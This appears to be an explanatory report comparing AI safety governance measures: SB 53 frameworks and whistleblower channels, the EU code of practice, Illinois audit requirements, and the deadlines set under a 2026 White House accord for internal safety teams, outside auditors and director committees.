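California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, and describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these procedures. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct with a public promise backed by fines. But as Stelling and colleagues pointed out, it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework, and vague wording makes a breach harder to prove.

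SB 53 also protects employees who report certain serious dangers or violations. Developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. These updates form a dated record of the company's response, but they go to the employee, so outsiders still lack such a record. The law's main provisions on frameworks and reporting channels also don't require a company to publish its review body's objections.

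Under the EU's code of practice, signatories have to give the AI Office a report on each model covered by the code's safety rules, including their reasons for going ahead. They must also keep records of important risk decisions for at least ten years. Someone in the company, such as the head of internal audit, helped by external auditors where appropriate, has to assure the directors that the risk procedures are adequate. A European official could therefore find out about an override that the public never hears of. An outsider would need the company or the AI Office to release the documents.

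The clearest audit rule is in Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements for frameworks. Anthropic has separately promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review won't assess whether the company's decisions were good, but it could show whether the board and the trust approved every risk report that needed their approval. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audit function, according to the Future of Life Institute.

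The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and IBM did not sign. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord isn't limited to some future system.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outsider then assesses the controls. An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

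The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
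| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

The last commitment could produce a safety committee meeting with a known date at each company, which would be new. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees of directors that could do the job. Google's and Meta's frameworks name no such committee and xAI's identifies no oversight body, so these companies may have to create one or give the work to an existing committee. However, the companies say only that they "will aim to have" the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

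The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Of the five commitments, only the plan for technical controls involves a public announcement, and none requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or its committee's objections. The auditors have no deadline, as Stan noted, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before its auditor finishes an assessment.
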